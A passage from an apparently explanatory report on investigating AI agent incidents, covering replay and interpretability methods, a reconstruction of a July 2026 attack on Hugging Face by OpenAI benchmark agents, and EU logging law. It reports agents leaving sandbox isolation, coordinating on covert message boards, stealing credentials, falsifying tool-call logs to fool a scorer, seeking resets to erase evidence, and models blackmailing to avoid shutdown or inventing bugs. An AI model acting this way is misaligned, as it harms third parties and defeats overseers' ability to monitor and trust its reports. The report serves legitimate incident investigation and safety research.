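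The opposite error occurs if the agent moves Mr B only when it sees both the note and the flag. Removing either one then has the full effect, so adding the two effects counts the same difference twice. Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, which averages how much an element adds over every possible order of introducing the elements. In the table above, the note adds 0.74 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after the flag, so its value is 0.37. The flag's value is also 0.37, and together they account for the whole 0.74.

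However, the two values would also be 0.37 if the agent needed both the note and the flag, so the clinic should report the four rates as well. Shah tested the method on artificial problems with known answers, including one that went wrong only if two particular steps both failed. The method correctly gave those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step a value near zero. These tests don't show how well it works on real agents.

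### How a rerun can differ from the original

A restored state may be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any differences had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the snapshots included that position, every restored run matched the live one.

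The final grade never differed in this test, so a comparison of outcomes alone would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to measure how well an unedited rerun matches the original before interpreting any edited one. Because the clinic compares rates, the restored agent needs to behave like the original on average but doesn't need to repeat it word for word. Even average behavior is difficult to confirm because there was only one original run.

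Editing the context may also make it unnatural. A deleted note can leave an odd gap, or the agent's earlier reasoning may still refer to it. Replacing the note with one of similar length that describes a routine visit would often give a better comparison than deleting it. The apparent source of a text matters as well as its content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

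An outside service may have changed since the run and kept no copy of its earlier state. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the missing results, though the agent would be responding to invented data. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the clinic can only test its successor, so the results would describe the successor's tendencies.

### Finding the step and the sentence

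An agent often decides on a harmful action before the step in which it acts. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to issue it, and does so in the next step. To find where the agent made the decision, an investigator can keep everything before a chosen step and have the agent redo that step and continue from there many times.

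Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the result. Suppose redoing the sub-agent's choice always moves Mr B, but redoing the agent's delegation message leaves him in place in a third of runs. The agent therefore committed to moving him when it wrote that message, and the clinic should check the message for instructions that left the sub-agent no alternative.

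*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies the same idea to single sentences in a chain of thought. Researchers keep the text before a sentence, have the model write the rest again many times, and compare the final answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives the measure as

importance = D_KL(p′ ‖ p)

where p is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence, and p′ is the distribution when a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If the agent moves Mr B 90% of the time after writing "Ms A is urgent", and 30% of the time after writing something else there, the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

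*Thought Anchors* found that, in two small reasoning models, sentences expressing plans or uncertainty mattered more than those containing calculations or recalled facts. An investigator who wants to know why the agent moved somebody might therefore start with the sentence that set the plan.

*Thought Branches* points out that models often restate a removed idea a few sentences later, which weakens this measure. Its revised measure keeps the idea out of the whole text. Otherwise, "Ms A is urgent" could seem unimportant only because the model soon wrote that she needed to be seen quickly.

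Resampling can also rule out an explanation that looks obvious. In tests, some models blackmail people who plan to delete them, and their reasoning mentions self-preservation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Macar and colleagues, who found that the sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. In related work, Hopman and colleagues found that removing an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals reduced its blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

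### Following a computation inside the model

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal computation, which replay does not examine. The model computes each word in a series of layers, and the intermediate results are numbers called activations. Randomness affects only the software's choice of each word. If investigators give the same model the exact text of the original run, including any hidden reasoning, it will compute almost the same activations again, even months later. They can therefore use activations as evidence about the original run, whereas replay produces new runs.

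One way to read a model's internals is to build an attribution graph, which shows how parts of the computation contribute to an output. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers build one by replacing hard-to-interpret components of the model with simpler ones trained to imitate them, then tracing which elements influence which.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, a plausible explanation that did not match the computation.

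The graph describes the imitation, so researchers still have to check their findings in the original model. An addition problem is also much shorter than an agent's run, in which thousands of words may influence a single tool call.

### Can a model report its own internal state?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether such reports can ever be accurate. The researchers told models that they might insert a "thought" into their activations. In some trials they added the pattern that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in control trials they added nothing. Models sometimes recognised when a concept had been inserted and named it. Claude Opus 4.1 reported the insertion immediately, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it.

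The control trials matter because the question itself encourages the model to answer yes. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half of the trials are controls, so it has no reason to expect an insertion every time. Even correct reports may contain invented detail. In the capital-letters trial, the model described the thought as "overly intense", which the researchers suspect was an embellishment prompted by the question's wording.

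These experiments show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, which the addition example might make a reader doubt. But the clinic's agent might still be unable to explain its choice, because naming a concept that someone has just inserted is a much narrower task than identifying what caused a decision.

### Reading words the model has not written

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that reads concepts from activations without asking the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer *i*, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation hᵢ would change the final layer's activation *z* at the same or a later word, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

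Jᵢ = E[∂z / ∂hᵢ]

Multiplying an activation by Jᵢ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to write, even if it never writes them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, replacing the unspoken concept gave the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

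As a control, the researchers represented the unspoken concepts by another method and separated the part that the J-lens can read from the rest. On 90 prompts, replacing the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Replacing the rest did so in 28%, although it made up most of the representation. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the readable part at its original values, so most of the effect of replacing the rest had passed through the readable part.

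The J-lens can miss decisions that do not depend on the readable part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the text in Spanish. They acknowledge that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the readable part in the same way. Choosing between two appointments could also be routine enough to bypass it.

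The method can help to check whether an agent recognises a rerun as a test. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the J-lens list contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. The researchers suppressed these and similar concepts and ran six prompts 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of the 180 runs. Similarly, if a clinic reran its agent with a copied calendar, the agent might recognise the copy and behave more carefully than it did with real patients.

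The researchers also applied the J-lens to transcripts from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In an internal Claude Code session, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked to find and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared in the list at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another transcript, the model had a sub-agent approve its action and then treated that approval as a person's, and the list contained "fake" and "fraud". If the clinic's agent had recorded a staff approval that nobody gave, a list like this could suggest that the false record was deliberate.

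But it would be weak evidence on its own. The researchers report suppressing the concepts in only one of the six audit scenarios, the blackmail case, so in the others the words may have accompanied the decision without affecting it. The words are also ambiguous, since the researchers treated "fake" as a sign of test recognition in the blackmail case and of deceptive intent in the approval case.

### From single steps to long runs

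No published work appears to have used internal evidence to explain a long run of an agent in ordinary use. The readouts from the Claude Code session come closest, but they cover selected words and do not explain the whole run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, has mostly dealt with single computations or single reasoning texts.

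Replay has been more successful with long runs, but mainly in simulations. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* had 66 steps on average, and its environment was built so that software could restore any state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued running the same agent from there, and the other identified three.

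Each method also depends on access that an investigator may not have.

| Method | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual replay | Stored input, the same model version, copies of the tools and data | How much one element changes the agent's tendency |
| Sentence resampling | The above, plus the full chain of thought and a way to restart the model partway through it | Which sentences changed the result |
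| Reading activations | The exact text of the run, and the model's weights or a developer willing to run the analysis | Which concepts were present at a given step |
| Changing activations | The above, plus a way to alter the computation while it runs | Whether a concept affected the result |

The clinic may be able to arrange a replay through its supplier. The internal analyses require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. If the developer does not publish the weights, only the developer can carry out or permit these analyses. Researchers can already use the J-lens on some open-weight models.

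On 28 July 2026, METR proposed how independent researchers could investigate the propensities of AI agents after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies of the model, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that had rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

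METR wants outside researchers investigating an incident to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigation would also test how removing parts of the training data changed the model's behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

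That would be out of proportion for one moved appointment. But after a serious incident, outsiders may be unable to run even the simplest test without the developer's help. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased research prototype, so nobody outside OpenAI could rerun it without the company's permission.

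## Reconstructing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them with impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, roughly 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran commands in its production systems and copied private code and data. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

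On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, but OpenAI supplied the data they used and drew on their findings, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

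### How two investigations met

Hugging Face had evidence of an intrusion but did not know who was behind it. It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

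On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research infrastructure. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs, but OpenAI says it had no sign yet that Hugging Face was involved. The next day, staff searched files that agents had stored in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI does not name, and found Hugging Face credentials. When they reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its systems. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

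Several attackers could have copied the same leaked credentials, so a credential match alone would have left doubt. The other two matches made coincidence very unlikely. Neither company could have made the comparison from its own records.

OpenAI had missed an earlier opportunity. On 27 June, another alert led its staff to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

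### Shared credentials and borrowed names

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package store so that they could install software. In May, agents used the credential to set up their first message board, without having to exploit any flaw. It could show that one of these workloads had posted a message, but not which one.

In early July, after agents had gained administrator access to the store, OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Messages still could not be reliably traced to the agents that wrote them, because agents could post on the next board under any name. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the board was "unauthenticated".

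The stolen credentials created a similar problem for Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where any other agent could get them. A log entry made with one of these credentials would point to a Hugging Face user who had nothing to do with the attack. Even after OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, nobody could tell from the credential alone which agent had used it.

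The only remaining identifiers were the names the agents had chosen for themselves. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. With more transcripts, they found that it usually did, but agents sometimes confused one another. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action.

Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they signed 429 messages by the end of that day. However, nothing tied a key to a particular run, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Investigators could not rely on credentials, names or signatures alone, so they had to match messages with the transcripts.

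### Six days with the records

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine researchers and used about $400,000 in free API credits to run AI agents that analysed the material.

The investigators first received an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. When the investigators took 15 random messages about the attack, they could trace only three to agents in this set. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six, and a larger test put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI provided every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified tool calls.

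Their other main source was a copy of the board made on 20 July. The storage area held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of short entries. Reassembling them gave about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The unclassified entries probably contain a few thousand more, which would bring the total to over 70,000.

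To find out which agent had written a message, the investigators' AI agents searched the transcripts for the tool call that posted it. The reasoning before the call could show why the agent wrote it, and other transcripts showed which agents had read it and what they did next. This corrected at least one serious misreading. "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was part of the names of two agents, but the investigators had taken it for a stage in a joint project. One of the two agents founded the main board, and the other took over its notes and became a leading coordinator.

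#### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. However, agents sometimes learned the real time from a tool, for example by asking the computer for the date. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ and later the time *t*₂, with *n* transcript entries between them, the investigators estimated the time of the *k*-th entry as

t = t₁ + (k ÷ n)(t₂ − t₁)

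For example, if an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:30 after another 60 entries, the twentieth entry would get the time 10:10. The formula spaces entries evenly in time, so one slow command can make the estimates around it inaccurate.

The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from those around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered parts of the transcripts where times were easy to estimate.

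OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The investigators had read ten of these times from tool results, and were correct to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and were correct to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to follow the attack from hour to hour, but not always to tell which of two agents acted first. One falsified tool call seemed to come before the board existed, and the investigators think its order, time or classification is probably wrong.

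#### Estimating what was missing

To estimate how complete the larger set was, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search for the author of each. It found the exact tool call for 93. For another six, it identified the agent responsible, or a script that agent had written, but not the exact action, usually because that part of the transcript was missing. It found no author for the remaining message.

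From this, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first conclusion is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because finding 99 authors out of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 94.5% to almost 100%. For the 93 exact actions, the interval is about 86% to 97%. The sample also favours agents that posted often, so an agent that wrote very little could be missing without affecting the result.

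Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through external file-sharing services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages within the package store. The investigators' searches suggest that channels outside the store carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

### Lost and falsified entries

Container resets account for part of the missing activity. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. A reset returned the container to an earlier state and erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory, but the messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent was puzzled by messages under its name that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

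Some agents tried to cause a reset, since it could have removed evidence of cheating. The investigators saw no successful attempt, but a successful one could have erased its own record.

Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The transcript might show a command that had not run, or output that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Agents developed these methods because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task.

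A harness log is usually better evidence than an agent's own description, but this case is a serious exception. The harness's record is reliable only if the agent cannot interfere with the software that runs its commands. A tamper-evident log would not have helped, because the entries were already false when they reached it.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for more ambitious ones and argue that agents capable of hiding the evidence completely would probably have left some partly successful attempts. The argument is reasonable, but their search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, so the figure of 96 is a minimum.

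OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI provided and attested were unredacted. Perhaps graders and monitors receive different logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy. The investigators' claim is better supported because they give a count and describe individual cases.

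Agents could also have changed the board itself before anyone copied it. They regained administrator access to the package store on 13 July and again on 19 July, the day before the copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and they consider a significant change unlikely. An earlier copy of the log's final hash, held outside OpenAI, could have shown whether the board had changed.

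The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out counterfactual replay with that model, so conclusions about its motives rest mainly on what it wrote and did at the time.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked. OpenAI describes a more familiar kind of cheating, in which the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks.

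Each task required an agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of a successful attack. Within hours of founding the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, and one confirmed the method against a real flag. They could have submitted the results at once, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would reject a flag unless the transcript showed that they had used the intended flaw. They still needed a way to make their answers look legitimate. The agents' ability to calculate the flags is the best evidence for the investigators' conclusion, because it left them little reason to steal any.

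The belief was false. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. An account based only on the actual scoring rules would make much of the agents' behaviour seem pointless.

The investigators also had an AI agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several reasons.

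| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agent had to choose a main reason, it chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or other agents' runs in about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The second category is also ambiguous, because a record of another agent's run might contain a solution but might also show what the scorer accepts.

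Several findings support OpenAI's view. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when the founder of the board sought access to a private set of earlier runs on CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks. Agents later downloaded private CyberGym files. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was trying to find other agents' hidden logs for its own task. OpenAI also found that its models had increasingly cheated during training by looking for answers.

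Each explanation probably applies to some agents, and often both apply to the same agent. The evidence supports the scorer as the more common motive, but the 60% figure is too uncertain to show by how much. Many agents had no clear plan and joined hoping to find something useful.

The reasoning text seems fairly good evidence. In it, agents openly discussed cheating and falsifying their tool calls, and a search for attempts to manipulate the written reasoning found none. The investigators are not sure why, but many agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would look only at their actions. For the falsified steps, the reasoning showed what happened more accurately than the recorded tool results did.

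Impossible tasks help explain why agents started to cheat. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Time may explain some of this difference, because agents work longer on impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

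### Requests from agents without authority

The task instructions allowed each agent to attack one assigned program through one specified flaw. Agents understood this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue.

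Many agents acted on requests from other agents. The leading coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Investigators can trace these requests much as they would trace a chain of delegation, but the requests conveyed no authority because no agent had permission to attack Hugging Face.

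The agents nevertheless treated the board as something like an employer. One considered using a compromised account to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A third agent found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it could explore what they gave access to because nobody on the board had told it to hold off.

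Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

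OpenAI attributes this cooperation partly to training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, but some also learned to use improvised channels, and training then reinforced this. The role of training matters for responsibility because, although a peer's request may explain why a particular agent joined the attack, OpenAI's training may explain why so many agents were willing to accept such requests.

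### Using AI to read the record

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators could not read them all. Instead, they had GPT-5.6 Sol search them all for 12 kinds of behaviour, including deception and attempts to alert people. The model explained what was happening in each passage it selected and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote summaries. The investigators checked selected excerpts, but the summaries alone came to well over a thousand pages.

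Wijk and colleagues report several errors in their analysis. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. The classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the researchers merged the two categories.

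In the researchers' most instructive example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and described it as a harmless diagnostic test. The AI-written summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent that proposed the change had the board's approval and might have believed that it had the owner's approval too.

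The second agent had made the same mistake about authority as the agents it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, which made it especially awkward to rely on its reading of the transcripts. The researchers found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript, so their overall impression of the agents may be too charitable. They did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out.

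Benchmarks suggest that models have trouble with much smaller cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labeled each run with the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

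The best score on the newer ReplayRCA benchmark is much higher but not comparable, because its scoring also counts repairs made after the original mistake.

Both benchmarks also assume that changing a single step could have prevented the failure. This is doubtful for the attack on Hugging Face, because agents often made the same discovery independently. Another message board was in use about five hours before the main one, and at least three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the first widely shared method appeared. If the founder of the main board had never posted, other agents might well have organised themselves elsewhere. For an incident like this, it makes more sense to look for conditions that affected many agents, such as the impossible tasks and the shared package store.

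The researchers still needed AI readers because no small team could have read the material in six days, but they believe that people with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. The most reliable findings are therefore those they checked against other evidence, such as the exact times from OpenAI. Findings that depend on a model's judgement of motives or deception deserve less confidence.

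### Who decided what the investigators could examine and publish

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The terms excluded the earlier message boards in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR had included all three questions in its July proposal for investigating serious incidents.

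OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. To protect trade secrets, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model, how often resets occurred and how large the agents' budgets were.

Critics say an investigation on these terms was not truly independent. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, could edit the result, and can decide whether to invite the same researchers back. Some critics want investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, and want the law to require this if necessary.

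In their published answer, the investigators say they took no payment apart from the API credits and stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond the removals they disclose. They add that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data than it had at first, which led to substantial revisions. They think the arrangement sets a strong precedent for voluntary cooperation.

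They also concede part of the criticism. They worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and acknowledge that this worry influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though readers can't tell how much.

The limits on scope probably harmed the investigation more than the redactions did. When OpenAI removed a detail, the investigators could often mark the gap and judge whether it mattered, but they could not do this for events they were not allowed to examine. For example, OpenAI reports that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. This may be the most important evidence about why the attack happened, but the investigators were not allowed to check it.

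## What the record exposes and what the law requires

The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack came from test tasks. An agent in ordinary use handles information about real people, and a transcript detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions will contain much of that information. European law requires some organisations to keep such records, but also limits how much they may keep and for how long.

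### What a transcript gives away

Most obviously, the record exposes the content of messages. The clinic's records include the e-mail to Mr B and would include any reply in which he explained why he could not come on another day.

A transcript also contains material that the agent read but never used. To find a slot for Ms A, the agent might load the whole week's calendar, with the names of sixty patients and the reason for each visit. Only two of those patients matter to the task, but the transcript will contain the whole list. If the harness stores the full input to every later call, the transcript will contain many copies of it.

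The reasoning text can add information that nobody gave the agent. The model might infer from test results that Ms A probably has cancer, or from Mr B's pattern of visits that he has depression. The inference may be wrong, and it may be recorded only in the transcript. EU law can treat such inferences as sensitive. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20) that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In that case, a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

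Even a log without content shows who dealt with whom and when. If the agent wrote to an oncology department and changed Ms A's appointment a minute later, a reader could guess why. Trace identifiers, which let an investigator collect all the records of one request, make this pattern easier to see.

Most of the people in the clinic's records never used the agent.

| Person | Contact with the agent | What the record may reveal |
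|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Gave it the task | Her request, her working hours, the moves she approved |
| Ms A | None | Her illness, its urgency, her new appointment |
| Mr B | Received an e-mail | His old and new appointments, the agent's guesses about his visit |
| Ms A's doctor | None | The note, and when the doctor wrote it |
| Other patients that week | None | Their names, times and reasons for coming |

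The receptionist at least knows that the agent exists, and many products let users delete conversations or change privacy settings. Ms A has no such control and may never learn that a transcript exists.

### When the reason is someone else's secret

A complete answer to Mr B's question would include Ms A's illness. Leaving out her name might not protect her. If the clinic told him that a more urgent patient had needed Thursday at 10:00, he could learn that she was seriously ill just by seeing who walked in at that time.

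The same problem arises whenever an agent shares out something scarce. A hiring agent may reject one applicant because of another applicant's CV. A scheduling agent may give someone the night shift because a colleague is pregnant. In each case, the person who lost out has a good claim to know the reason, but the reason consists of facts about someone else, who has a good claim to keep them private.

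### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. Four of the Act's provisions directly concern agents' records.

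| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping the logs under its control for at least six months | Same dates |
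| Article 86 | Deployer | An explanation for a person whom a decision adversely affects (Annex III only) | 2 August 2026 |

Article 12 leaves providers considerable freedom over what to log. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Logs for those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 does not mention tool calls, reasoning text or grants of authority. It also does not require tamper-evident logs.

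Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. If a decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is much less than a causal account. A bank could probably comply without rerunning the model, by explaining that the model had scored the application and that the applicant's debts had weighed most heavily.

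Providers and deployers were originally due to meet the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready.

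Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates concern Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. As a result, someone whom a hiring agent rejects in early 2027 may be able to demand an explanation from a company that has no duty under the Act to keep the logs behind it. The wording also leaves room for the company to reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules that classify systems are among those postponed to December 2027.

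### Agents outside these rules

Annex III classifies systems by their use, so the technology inside them matters little. The rules would cover an agent that sorts job applications, assesses people's creditworthiness or evaluates claims for public benefits on an authority's behalf. They would usually not cover an agent that writes code, books travel or shops, even if it had broad access to its user's accounts.

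The clinic's agent is probably outside them too. The nearest entry in Annex III covers systems that triage emergency patients, whereas the clinic books ordinary appointments. Mr B's lawyer might argue that ranking patients by urgency is triage, but the argument looks weak because the clinic has no emergency service. Scheduling software also rarely has the medical purpose that would make it a medical device under Annex I.

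Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the clinic let its agent decide which emergency patients see a doctor first, the clinic could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 12.

The logging duties would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either. OpenAI was running those agents in an internal test, which is not a use listed in Annex III, and the Act also excludes most research and testing before release.

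### Duties to keep less

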